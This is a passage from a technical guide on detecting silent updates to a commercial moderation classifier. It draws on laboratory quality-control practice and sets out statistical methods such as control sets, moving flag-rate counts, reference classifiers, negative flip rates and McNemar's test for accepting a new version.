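The first rule would cause a false alarm on about 221 days a year, and staff would soon ignore it. The second would cause one on about 19 days a year. Adding the 2-2s rule to the second would raise the daily false-alarm rate from 5 to 7 percent. If the forum wants only one false alarm in 100 days, it needs a limit of about 3.5 standard deviations.

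These figures assume that the forum knows each standard deviation exactly. If it estimates the mean and standard deviation from only five runs, a new result will be more than three estimated standard deviations away about 5 percent of the time, not 0.27 percent. With 20 scores, the three-standard-deviation rule would then fire on about 66 percent of days. With twenty baseline runs, it would fire on about 16 percent of days.

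The full control set of 200 items and 13 categories produces 2,600 scores per run, and about seven of them would be beyond three standard deviations by chance. The forum should therefore base its alarm on the number of unusual scores rather than on each one. It can't calculate the threshold from the normal distribution alone, because scores for the same text tend to move together. Replaying the baseline runs gives a better estimate of how many unusual scores to expect.

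Checking repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm over time. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, run every day, has a 97 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Using sequential drift detection to test the API economy* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2021) describes a test that avoids this. The test starts from the baseline frequency of each outcome, updates the estimate after every observation, and compares how well the baseline and the updated estimate fit all the data so far. For a 1 percent false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period, it raises an alarm only when the updated estimate fits more than 100 times better. The paper applies the test to patterns of software calls, but it could also suit flags from repeated inputs. Because the test includes the entire history, it responds slowly to a new change after a long quiet period.

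### What the serology study changed

Wang and colleagues found that standard rules can become almost useless when the test itself keeps changing. Most of the 88 reagent lot changes they examined shifted the control results noticeably, one by 7.71 standard deviations. Westgard-type rules rejected 26 percent of control results for hepatitis B and more than half for hepatitis C. Wang and colleagues counted these rejections as false because the controls were still on the correct side of the cutoff. Ordinary scatter contributed to the rejections, but a lot change could also break the 2-2s rule repeatedly because the laboratory was comparing new results with the old lot's mean.

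Under their revised rules, a negative control fails only if it exceeds the upper limit, because a lower reading is further from a false positive. Positive controls keep the 1-3s and 2-2s rules. After every lot change, the laboratory calculates a new mean and standard deviation from the first 15 results. In the following six months, the median false-rejection rate was 15 percent with these rules and 26 percent with the Westgard-type rules. Both sets caught every simulated result that had crossed the cutoff, though errors that large are easy to detect.

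The forum should reset its baseline only after the new version has passed a test on the validation set, rather than copy the automatic reset. A laboratory can identify a new lot by its number and test it on patient samples before trusting it, but a silent update comes with no such notice. If the forum recalculated its baseline automatically whenever scores moved, it would erase the evidence of the update and treat the new behaviour as normal.

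The software can treat a fall in the scores of harmful items differently from a rise in the scores of harmless ones, but only when deciding how urgent an alarm is, because both are equally good evidence of an update. The fall could mean that dangerous posts are getting through, so the software might alert someone at night, while the rise can usually wait until morning.

An alarm shows only that something has changed, not that the product has become less safe. On the 443 cases that Tuzhykov resent unchanged, Tuteliq's new release raised recall from 90.0 to 97.3 percent and the false-positive rate from 2.2 to 3.1 percent. A control set would probably have raised an alarm over this release, even though many deployers would have welcomed it. When an alarm goes off, the forum should first repeat the run and check its own code. If it normally uses an alias and a pinned version still exists, it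 can send the set to both. If the results shift only on the alias, this suggests that the provider has pointed it to a new model. The forum then needs labelled items to find out whether the change is an improvement.

### MASA, a cheaper way to measure which errors changed

Testing with labelled items can require many paid requests. MASA, which Chen and colleagues developed alongside their study of commercial services, needs fewer because it concentrates on items whose results are hardest to predict. It estimates the change in the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label gets each predicted label. For a safety classifier, this shows changes in missed harmful messages separately from changes in wrongly flagged harmless ones.

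MASA first divides the labelled items into groups by their true label and their difficulty, which a cheap model can estimate. If the classifier flags a share f of a group, the group's uncertainty is

u = √(2f(1 − f))

This is zero if the classifier flags all or none of the group, and highest if it flags half. The best number of queries for each group is proportional to the group's share of the dataset multiplied by u. Here is an illustration with 1,000 queries.

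| Group | Share of dataset | Flagged | Queries in proportion to size | Queries by MASA's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm | 20% | 99% | 200 | 90 |
| Borderline harm | 20% | 60% | 200 | 450 |
| Harmless text that resembles harm | 30% | 10% | 300 | 415 |
| Clearly harmless text | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 45 |

In this example, the second allocation needs about 39 percent fewer queries for the same overall accuracy. The deployer doesn't know the new version's flag rates in advance, so MASA estimates them as it goes. It sends two items from each group, then repeatedly samples from the group that seems to contribute most to the remaining error. It also gives extra weight to groups it has sampled little, in case their first results were misleading.

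Chen and colleagues tried this on Amazon's sentiment service with a set of Yelp reviews. The service had become better at recognising negative reviews and slightly worse at positive ones. With 2,000 queries, MASA's estimates of these changes were off by about 0.1 percentage points. Across the 12 changes they had found in commercial services, MASA needed 51 to 94 percent fewer queries than random sampling for the same accuracy. In the Amazon case, it needed about 4,500 queries instead of 19,700.

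A deployer can also give some errors more weight, for example to make the estimate of missed harmful messages the most accurate. But MASA is less useful to the forum than these savings suggest, because it needs a large labelled dataset and labelling usually costs more than querying. It also compares the new results only with the old totals. If the forum has saved the old result for every item, it can compare item by item, which usually needs fewer items. MASA is most useful for a deployer that already has many labels but pays for each request or has a strict rate limit.

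### B3IT, which watches inputs on which a model wavers

Some deployers use a general language model as their classifier and receive only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a cheap way to detect changes in such a model. A language model writes one token at a time, and at a setting called temperature zero it should always choose the token with the highest score. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding and small differences in how the servers process requests can determine which one the model chooses. The same prompt then gets different answers on different tries. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the prompt gets the same answer every time.

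The method has two stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one answer. Send five of these another 50 times each to record how often each answer appears.
2. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each, and compare the new answers with the recorded frequencies.

Chauvin and colleagues compare the old and new answer frequencies using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now always gives one, the distance is 0.5. But a single check is noisy. With only three tries, the same model would give one answer every time in a quarter of cases even if it hadn't changed, which also produces a distance of 0.5. Averaging over five prompts and several days makes such false alarms much less likely.

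B3IT was first tested on nine open models altered by known amounts, through extra training, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged model, B3IT gave the changed one the larger distance about 90 percent of the time. For models with a single step of extra training, the figure was 87 percent. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, the best alternative that also used only text scored 61 percent, and reaching 88 percent with it cost $67 a year.

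They then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. One of the eight matched Together AI's announcement that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Two others may have a similar explanation, and the rest are unconfirmed. At these endpoints' lower prices, hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

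B3IT works only on endpoints where suitable prompts can be found, which was at most 78 percent of the 131 endpoints searched. Prompts that produced varying outputs on one model were hardly more likely than other prompts to do so on a different model, so a deployer has to search again after each accepted update. B3IT can also flag changes that would never affect a moderation decision.

A classifier that returns scores doesn't need this search, because its scores can show a small shift directly. The forum can still apply the same principle by including items whose scores respond strongly to small changes. B3IT would be more useful with a service that returns only flags. It uses inputs like the 74 Tuteliq cases that changed decision between identical runs. If a text normally gets flagged on half of its tries, ten identical results in a row would occur by chance in only about one of every 500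 sets of ten tries. No published test seems to have applied B3IT to a dedicated safety classifier, so it is unclear how common such texts are or how long they remain useful.

### Changes that fixed inputs can miss

Providers often introduce a new version gradually. If 5 percent of requests go to the new model at random, about 10 of the forum's 200 items will reach it. The average score will barely move, but several of those items may be far from their baselines. The forum needs to send at least 59 requests for a 95 percent chance that at least one reaches the new version. If the provider instead assigns whole accounts to one version, a test account could stay on the old model while the forum's users get the new one, so the forum should send the control set through the same account as live messages.

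Regions can differ in the same way. A forum that sends European messages to one server and American ones to another should run the set on both servers and keep a separate baseline for each. Otherwise a routine switch between servers could look like an update, and an update in one region could go unnoticed.

Caching can hide a change completely. To save computing costs, a provider or the forum's own software might store the result for a text and return it whenever the same text is submitted. The control set would then keep getting the old scores while new messages went to the new model. Unusually fast responses, or scores that suddenly stop varying, may indicate caching. The forum can turn off its own cache for the test. To get around a provider's cache, it can prepare 30 versions of an item with trivial differences, such as another username, score them all during the baseline period and use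 a different one each day. This only works until a cached version is reused, so the forum needs to keep adding new ones.

An update may also affect only content that the control set lacks. Between 2020 and 2021, Microsoft's emotion-recognition service changed noticeably on only one of the four face datasets that Chen and colleagues tried. A deployer testing with only the other three would have missed the change. An English control set could miss an update to how the classifier handles Ukrainian, and a set of short messages could miss a new length limit. Monitoring real messages can help detect such changes.

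Finally, a provider might recognise the test inputs and handle them differently. None of the studies above found a provider doing this deliberately, but it could happen by accident, for example if the provider trains on text that customers send often. Two hundred identical messages at midnight every night are easy to spot, and the single random tokens that B3IT can use are even easier. The forum can spread its items through the day among real messages and leave out any label marking them as tests. As a further check, it can use its sealed reserve of items that the provider has never seen.

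## Detect a change in live traffic

A deployer can also look for signs of an update in the classifier's scores for live traffic. Users' messages cover content that a control set lacks, and the provider already scores them. Laboratories monitor patients' results in the same way, and a case from Australia shows how useful and how unreliable this can be.

### The gentamicin recalls

The antibiotic gentamicin can damage the kidneys and hearing if too much builds up in the blood, so hospitals measure its level. On 25 May 2016, Roche recalled several reagent lots of its gentamicin test in Australia because they gave results 15 to 20 percent too high. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) examines how one laboratory missed the error.

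The laboratory's control results broke none of the three main rules it applied. A weaker warning appeared but went away on further testing. The laboratory also took part in proficiency testing, which compared it with others using the same kit. Those laboratories all had the same error, so its results looked normal. The Roche laboratories as a group differed clearly from those using other methods, but staff probably blamed the test material for not behaving like patients' blood.

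Koerbin and colleagues then went back through the patients' results. For each block of 100 consecutive results, they calculated the average and counted how many were above the laboratory's cutoff of 1.0 mg/L. They set limits at three standard deviations, using results from early 2015. The count would have raised an alarm on 13 March 2016 and the average on 20 March, about two months before the recall.

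The laboratory switched to another company's test in June. Roche's test came back in September with an instruction to multiply results by 0.8, and the laboratory started using it again on 20 October. The correction was wrong and made results 20 percent too low. This time several control results fell below their limits. But the laboratory had reset its control targets when it changed methods, and it was still using narrow limits adapted from the other company's test, so staff decided only to monitor the problem. The second recall came on 20 March 2017, after five months of use.

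The two patient statistics, the average and the count, also mostly failed to detect this error. Neither raised an alarm at this laboratory. At a second laboratory in the same network, only the count did, five days before the recall. Gentamicin levels vary a lot between patients, so the first laboratory's limits were wide, at 40 percent from the mean for the average and 50 percent for the count.

Those wide limits also make the earlier success less convincing. A rise of 15 to 20 percent should not by itself move an average past a limit 40 percent away, so chance or a change in patients probably contributed. At the second laboratory, the average crossed its limit in November 2015, six months before the first recall. Koerbin and colleagues don't establish when the error began, so the crossing could have been early detection or a false alarm.

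### A moving average and a moving count

For a classifier, the two statistics become the average score and the flag rate in each category. If s is a message's score, t is the latest message, N is the window (the number of recent messages included) and T is the threshold, then:

moving average = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−N+1)) ÷ N

moving count = how many of those N scores are above T

flag rate = moving count ÷ N

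Each new message replaces the oldest one in the window. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* also describes an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent results more weight. The new average is λ times the latest score plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Lim, Badrick and Loh (2020) compared the average and the count in *Patient-based quality control for glucometers*. They added artificial errors to 12,334 glucose readings from one hospital ward in Singapore. When readings were 0.3 mmol/L too high, the count detected the error every time, after a median of 992 readings. The average detected it 69 percent of the time, after a median of 1,718 readings. When the error was large, with readings 1.5 mmol/L too low, the average was faster, taking 119 readings while the count took 197. The count's advantage may be smaller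 in practice, because Lim and colleagues did not fully optimise the average and set the count's limits on the same readings they used for the test.

Detection speed depended heavily on the cutoff. The most common reading was 6.7 mmol/L. With a window of 270 and a cutoff of 6.2, the count took 611 readings to detect an error of 0.5, but with a cutoff of 8.3 it took 2,128. A cutoff near the most common reading works well because a small shift moves many readings across it. Few messages score near the forum's threshold of 0.40, so the forum could also count messages scoring above 0.05 or 0.10. The count at 0.40 still measures how many messages reach reviewers.

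The window size depends on how large a change the deployer wants to detect. The forum normally holds 2.0 percent of messages for review. If only chance made the number held in a window of N messages vary, its standard deviation would be √(N × 0.02 × 0.98). For a window of 10,000 messages, that is 14, so a limit three standard deviations below the expected 200 is 158. If an update cuts the rate to 1.5 percent, each new message lowers the expected count by 0.005, so it reaches the limit after about 8,400 messages.

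| Window | Expected count | Lower limit | Delay if the rate falls to 1.5% | Delay if it falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 messages | 40 | 21 | Long and unpredictable | About 1,250 messages |
| 10,000 messages | 200 | 158 | About 8,400 messages | About 2,800 messages |
| 40,000 messages | 800 | 716 | About 16,800 messages | About 5,600 messages |

At 5,000 messages a day, the forum receives 8,400 messages in a little under two days. The shortest window is best for detecting a drastic change but may miss a moderate one for weeks, so the forum could run a short and a long window together.

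Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. In *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this on six blood tests. Their best moving-average settings used a window of three results and required five or ten consecutive alarms. They measured the delay to the first alarm in the run, although staff would learn of the problem only after the last. A three-message window would be useless for a flag rate of 2 percent, since three messages usually contain no flag.

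### When the traffic itself changes

The delays in the table are optimistic because flag rates also change when users or events do. For a product with 1,000,000 messages a day and a flag rate of 2 percent, the sampling error is √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or only about 140 flags, so limits based on it would run from 1.96 to 2.04 percent. An exam week or a heated football match could easily push the rate outside those limits.

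The limits should instead come from the differences between ordinary days. If daily volume is fairly constant, the deployer can take the average absolute difference between one day's rate and the next, multiply it by 2.66, and set the limits that far above and below the mean rate. With an average difference of 0.10 percentage points, the limits are 1.73 and 2.27 percent, so a fall to 1.6 percent would raise an alarm but a fall to 1.8 percent would not.

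Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) extend this method to changing volumes in *The I′-chart*. If y is a day's flag rate and n its number of messages, each pair of successive days gives an estimate of the variation:

σ_i = √(π ÷ 2) × |y_i − y_(i−1)| ÷ √(1 ÷ n_i + 1 ÷ n_(i−1))

The limits for day i are the overall rate plus or minus 3 × (average σ) ÷ √n_i, so they widen on days with less traffic. In data from a children's diabetes clinic in Denmark, an ordinary chart raised an alarm for April 2020. Adjusting the limits for the small number of children seen during lockdown removed the alarm. The method needs about 20 to 25 data points and works poorly with seasonal patterns. A deployer whose users behave differently at weekends should therefore first divide each day's rate by the usual rate for that weekday.

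A deployer can also adjust for who is posting. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) did this for patients in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays. For each possible finding, they used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the product was to report it. They then added up the evidence, scan by scan, that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. A forum could use language, account age and section of the site instead. If p is a message's expected chance of a flag, the evidence that the odds have halved is:

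- ln(0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5p)) if the classifier flags the message
- ln(1 ÷ (1 − 0.5p)) if it does not.

An unflagged message adds 0.010 to the total when p is 2 percent and 0.051 when p is 10 percent, so a missing flag counts about five times as much where flags are normally common. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and an alarm sounds when it passes a limit the deployer set by simulation.

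This method raised four alarms across 898 X-rays at one hospital trust, even though neither vendor updated its product during the study. The alarms may have come from differences between patients other than age and sex, or from chance, since Luis and colleagues tested many findings. They could not repeat the analysis at a second trust because the platform had kept its raw data for only 30 days. A deployer should keep its logs for much longer than it expects to take to notice a change.

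Comparing people with themselves avoids part of the problem. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) track the share of patients whose result differs unusually from their own previous one. The forum could similarly compare flag rates between two weeks using only accounts that posted in both. This removes the effect of users joining or leaving, but not the effect of regular users reacting to the news.

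A sudden change in several unrelated streams of messages is stronger evidence. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) used Perspective to score comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube throughout 2022. In May, many comments began to get much lower scores, and the average score fell on all three platforms at once. They considered it unlikely that users everywhere had become more polite immediately after the classifier changed, and stayed that way.

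They could check this because they had about 3,500 human-labelled comments from August 2021, which they used to work out what a given score meant under each version of Perspective. After this correction, estimated toxicity rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X, so most of the apparent drop had come from the change in the classifier.

### Run a reference classifier on the same messages

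Most deployers don't have three independent platforms to compare, but they can host a frozen reference classifier. It scores the same messages as the provider's classifier, so a change in what users write should usually affect both sets of scores, while a change at the provider affects only the provider's scores. The illustration below is for the product with a million messages a day.

| | Normal week | Provider's classifier changes | Users post less harm |
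|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's flag rate | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Reference classifier's flag rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Provider's rate ÷ reference rate | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| What to suspect | – | The classifier | The input |

The ratio usually varies less from day to day than either rate, so its limits can be narrower. The reference classifier doesn't have to be as good as the provider's or run on every message. If it ran on a random tenth of the messages, the sampling error of its rate would be only about 0.05 percentage points.

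The deployer should also count the messages on which the two classifiers disagree. Suppose an update stops flagging 4,000 messages a day and starts flagging 4,000 others. The flag rate stays at 2.0 percent, but disagreements will probably rise. The messages that only the reference classifier flags are a good place to look for newly missed harm. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI agents, warns that such disagreements identify cases to investigate but don't measure errors. Someone has to judge the messages independently to measure errors.

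The comparison can mislead in several ways:

- Users adopt a code word that the reference classifier recognises and the provider's does not. The provider's rate falls and the reference rate holds, exactly as after an update. If scores on the control set haven't moved, new language is the likelier explanation.
- A fault in the deployer's own software cuts off the end of each message before either classifier receives it. Both rates fall, and the deployer wrongly concludes that users have changed.
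- The frozen reference classifier gets worse as language changes. This usually widens the gap between the two gradually, whereas an update is more likely to cause a sudden jump.
- Both classifiers miss the same harm, so they continue to agree.

Different models can often make the same mistakes. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran five independently trained models of their own alongside a commercial product that detects bleeding in brain scans. The product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those (23 percent), so comparing their outputs would have missed these errors. Most involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect changes in a product, but they didn't test this.

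Comparing unlabelled outputs cannot detect every change. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested several such signals on about 590,000 transactions. Together, the signals detected every artificial shift in what the transactions looked like, but they detected nothing when the transactions looked the same and only which ones were fraudulent had changed. A forum would have the same problem if a harmless phrase became a threat within one community.

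### DriftGuard and harm hidden in the total

The overall rate can also stay steady while one kind of harm changes. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DriftGuard*, a study of toxicity moderation. They trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of human-labeled news comments, then ran it on 6,500 comments from 2017.

| Measure | Change from older comments | Alarm? |
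|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall wording (0 = identical) | 0.078, against a limit of 0.30 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.0007 | No |
| Share of comments flagged as toxic | −0.1 percentage points | No |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | +3.3 percentage points | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 percentage points | Yes |

A deployer watching only the average score and flag rate would have seen almost no change. But the result is weaker evidence about silent updates than it may appear, because Xin and colleagues studied input drift rather than a classifier change. Their 0.30 limit for wording was also so loose that it raised no alarm even when they switched to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people had written specifically to fool classifiers. About half of the 2017 comments in the test were toxic, far more than on most forums.

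An update could make the classifier worse at recognising abuse of one group and stricter about something else, leaving the overall flag rate about the same. The deployer should calculate flag rates separately for each category, language and group that matters to it. Changes take longer to detect in small categories. A category with 100 flags a day has a sampling error of about 10 flags, so a drop of half would show up within a day, but a 10 percent drop would take at least a week or two to detect.

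Both measures that raised alarms depended on human labels. A live product doesn't get these labels automatically, so people have to read and label some of the messages.

### Human review, appeals and user reports

Each source of human judgement catches different mistakes.

| Source | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of passed messages | Harm that every classifier misses | Rare harm, unless the sample is huge |
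| Passed messages that the reference classifier flags | Harm the provider's classifier has begun to miss | Harm that both classifiers miss |
| Appeals | Harmless messages that the classifier has begun to block | Anything the product published |
| User reports | Harm that other users see and object to | Private chats, and harm that readers welcome |

Reading a random sample of messages is the fairest method but also the slowest. At the large product's rate of one harmful message in 20,000, a team that reads 500 a day will find one about every 40 days. The team can find more by reading a larger share of the riskier messages, then weighting the results to correct for this, as for the validation set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this daily, with a language model as the labeller and a set of trusted labels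 to check it. A deployer looking for silent updates should choose the riskier messages by the reference classifier's scores. If it used the provider's scores, an update could move newly missed messages into the low-scoring group, where the team reads very few.

Suppose the reference classifier normally flags 6,000 passed messages a day. The team reads a random tenth of them and finds 3 harmful messages, which suggests about 30 in total. After a suspected update, the classifier flags 8,500 passed messages in a day, and a random tenth contains 9 harmful ones, which suggests about 90 in total. Chance alone would produce a one-day split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15 percent of the time. If the same pattern continued for a week, the samples would contain 63 harmful messages, compared with 21 in a normal week, and chance alone would very rarely produce a split that uneven.

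Reviewers can change as well. At one of the two trusts in the X-ray study, four doctors became more likely to accept the product's findings over ten sessions, although the vendors had not updated the products. Luis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the doctors had learned when to trust the product or had begun to rely on it too much. A deployer that uses reviewers' agreement with the classifier as a signal should occasionally give the reviewers old messages with known labels, without showing the scores.

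The share of appeals that moderators uphold is more useful than the number of appeals. A new "appeal" button can double the number even if the classifier hasn't changed, but if the upheld share rises from 10 to 25 percent, the classifier is probably blocking more harmless messages. Many users never appeal, especially if they are new or don't write the site's main language, so a low number doesn't prove that the classifier works well for them.

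User reports can quickly reveal a rise in missed messages on a busy public site. On the large product, where reports lead moderators to 80 percent of missed messages within an hour, an update that doubled the misses from 50 to 100 a day would raise confirmed reports from about 40 to 80. A daily count of 40 has a sampling error of only about 6, so the increase would probably be noticeable on the first day. But readers of a self-harm forum may answer a worrying post with sympathy instead of reporting it, so its staff would need to read a sample of those posts themselves.

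## Test the updated classifier against the old one

After an alarm from the control set or live traffic, the deployer runs the new version on its labelled validation set and compares each result with the old version's stored result for the same item. It then checks whether the differences are within its acceptance limits.

### Pair each new result with the old one

For the forum, the test has seven steps:

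1. Run the control set just before and just after the validation set. If the control scores differ between the two runs, the provider may still be rolling out the update, and the results could mix two versions.
2. Keep the thresholds and the text preparation as they were. A different threshold may suit the new version better, but finding it is a separate job.
3. Treat an item that gets no score as the product would. The forum publishes posts when no score arrives, so a harmful post without a score counts as a miss.
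4. Match each new result with the old result for exactly the same text, using the stored fingerprint.
5. Sort the harmful items into those that both versions catch, those that only the old one catches, those that only the new one catches, and those that neither catches. Do the same for harmless items, and repeat the count for each category and language.
6. Compare the changes with the acceptance limits.
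7. Read the items whose result changed.

Here is an illustration with 1,000 harmful items, 200 of them about self-harm.

| | Self-harm | Other harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions catch | 156 | 744 | 900 |
| Only the old version catches | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Only the new version catches | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Neither version catches | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total items | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Old recall | 96% | 93.5% | 94% |
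| New recall | 79% | 99% | 95% |

Overall recall rises by one point, but 36 of the 40 new misses are about self-harm, where recall falls by 17 points.

Even the rise in overall recall depends on the mix of items in the set, where self-harm makes up 20 percent. If self-harm made up half of the harmful messages on the forum, the update would lower overall recall there from about 95 to 89 percent. The update lowers overall recall once self-harm exceeds about 24 percent of harmful messages.

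The harmless items need the same treatment. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 80 of 8,000 harmless messages. The new one clears 20 of those and flags 22 others, for a total of 82. The false-positive rate barely changes, even though 42 messages get a different result.

Reading the changed items can reveal patterns that the counts don't show. If most of the 36 new misses are indirect hints, the forum knows what to look for in its live traffic. Some apparent mistakes will be labeling errors. Staff should check the new catches as carefully as the new misses, because correcting only the labels that count against the new version would make it look better than it is.

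### Negative flip rates

The 40 new misses are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of a total, but papers use different totals. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all the items, which gives 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4.0 percent here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old version got right, which gives 40 ÷ 940 = 4.3 percent.

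The gap is small only because the old version was right so often. If it had caught just 500 of the 1,000 items, the same 40 flips would be 4 percent by one definition and 8 percent by the other. Mixing harmful and harmless items distorts the rate much more. Adding the 8,000 harmless messages and their 22 negative flips would lower the rate to 0.7 percent and make a serious loss of recall look trivial. A deployer should calculate separate rates for harmful and harmless items and state the denominator of each.

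Negative flips are normal even when a model gets better. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Each was right on 78.3 percent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If half of those differences were for the worse, switching models would have caused negative flips on 5.2 percent of the images. Replacing a much weaker, older model with one of these still caused negative flips on about 3 percent. These are image models from before 2021, so the percentages may not apply to text moderation, but there is little reason to expect a new moderation model to make exactly the same mistakes as the old one.

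Providers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for departing from the old one, with an extra penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. A deployer can't train someone else's classifier this way, but a large customer could ask its provider to.

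### McNemar's test and the acceptance limit

McNemar's test is the usual way to judge whether two sets of paired yes/no results differ by more than chance. It ignores the items on which the versions agree. If the update made no difference to recall, an item that flipped would be equally likely to flip either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(newly caught − newly missed)² ÷ (newly caught + newly missed)

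Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. For all 1,000 items, the statistic is 10² ÷ 90 = 1.1, so the rise in recall could easily be due to chance. For the self-harm items, it is 34² ÷ 38 = 30.4, which chance would almost never produce. With fewer than about 25 flips, the deployer should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead.

It is tempting to accept an update whenever this test finds no significant difference. But a small set will rarely find one, however bad the update is, so a deployer could pass almost anything by testing it on too few items. The deployer needs evidence that any fall in recall is smaller than its acceptance limit. A confidence interval for the change provides this. If b is the share of items that flip for the better, w the share that flip for the worse and n the number of items, the 90 percent interval is approximately

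b − w ± 1.645 × √((b + w − (b − w)²) ÷ n)

The new version passes if the whole interval is above the limit and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the limit is inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. A version exactly at the limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing. The table applies this rule with a limit of a two-point fall and adds two invented tests to the example.

| Test | Newly missed | Newly caught | McNemar's test | Change in recall, in points | Result |
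|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, all 1,000 items | 40 | 50 | Not significant | −0.6 to +2.6 | Pass |
| Example, 200 self-harm items | 36 | 2 | Significant | −21.7 to −12.3 | Fail |
| A set of only 100 items | 6 | 2 | Not significant | −8.6 to +0.6 | Inconclusive |
| A set of 20,000 items | 500 | 400 | Significant | −0.7 to −0.3 | Pass |

With 100 items, recall may have fallen by more than eight points, even though McNemar's test was not significant. With 20,000 items, the fall is almost certainly real but too small to matter to this deployer. An exact method is more reliable than this formula for intervals based on only a few flips, such as the one for 100 items.

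The same kind of interval for the change in the false-positive rate, calculated from the 8,000 harmless messages, runs from −0.11 to +0.16 points. The large product described earlier allowed a rise of up to 0.25 points, so the new version would stay within its limit.

Setting separate limits for several categories makes it harder for an acceptable version to pass. With four categories, a version that has an 80 percent chance of passing each one has only a 41 percent chance of passing all four, if the results are independent. Raising the chance for each category to 95 percent would raise the overall chance to 81 percent, but that takes more labelled items.

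### How laboratories compare two lots

Laboratories do a similar comparison with far fewer samples. The main guideline, EP26, comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, a US standards body. Its current edition, *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen and Bachmann, 2022), divides the work into two stages. The laboratory first decides, once for each test, how large a difference would matter medically and what risk of a wrong decision it will accept. It then measures a few patient samples with the old and new reagent lots each time the lot changes.

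Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences*, tried the first edition of EP26 on 16 blood tests in Guangzhou, mostly for hormones and tumour markers. In their existing routine, they used five patient samples from across the range and accepted a lot if at least four differed by less than a limit. Under EP26, they chose samples near the levels at which doctors make decisions, averaged the differences at each level, and compared that average with a limit. This took 3 to 12 samples per test, and six tests needed more than five.

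The study found that only 62 of the 245 sample comparisons the laboratory made in 2019, about a quarter, were near a decision level. That gap is more useful to know about than the study's evidence for EP26. All 32 results that Tao and colleagues could judge by both methods passed both, so the study can't show which method is better at catching a bad lot.

It also shows one way to get the limit wrong. Tao and colleagues derived their limits from each test's ordinary scatter, so a less precise test got a looser limit. At high levels of vitamin B12, the new limit was twice as wide as the old one. Scatter was 3.3 to 5.0 percent within individual lots but 5.6 percent across all lots together, so past differences between lots had loosened the limit for future ones. A deployer would make the same mistake by basing its acceptance limit on how much earlier updates had changed recall.

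A laboratory can manage with so few samples because each one gives a measurement, and a faulty lot often shifts most samples in the same direction. Suppose a test has a scatter of 5 percent and a new lot raises every result by 10 percent. With four samples measured once on each lot, the average difference has a standard error of 3.5 percent, so the shift will usually stand out. A classifier update raises some scores and lowers others, so the average change can be zero even when many items cross the threshold. The deployer therefore has to count flips, which takes hundreds of items.

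EP26 covers tests that use a cutoff to turn a measurement into a yes/no result, but not tests that report only yes or no, so it doesn't cover a deployer that gets only flags. The guideline also excludes tests whose results laboratories expect to shift with every new lot, such as some measures of blood clotting. A completely new moderation model is closer to those tests than to an ordinary lot change.

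### Small changes that add up

The clearest failure of lot-by-lot checks was missing an upward drift in results for insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), which doctors measure when they suspect a patient produces too much growth hormone. According to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Ravinder Singh, Ph.D., and Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich, Ph.D., Comment on Hormone Measurement* (2018), staff eventually traced the drift to inconsistent reagent lots, and the clinic later replaced the commercial test with its own.

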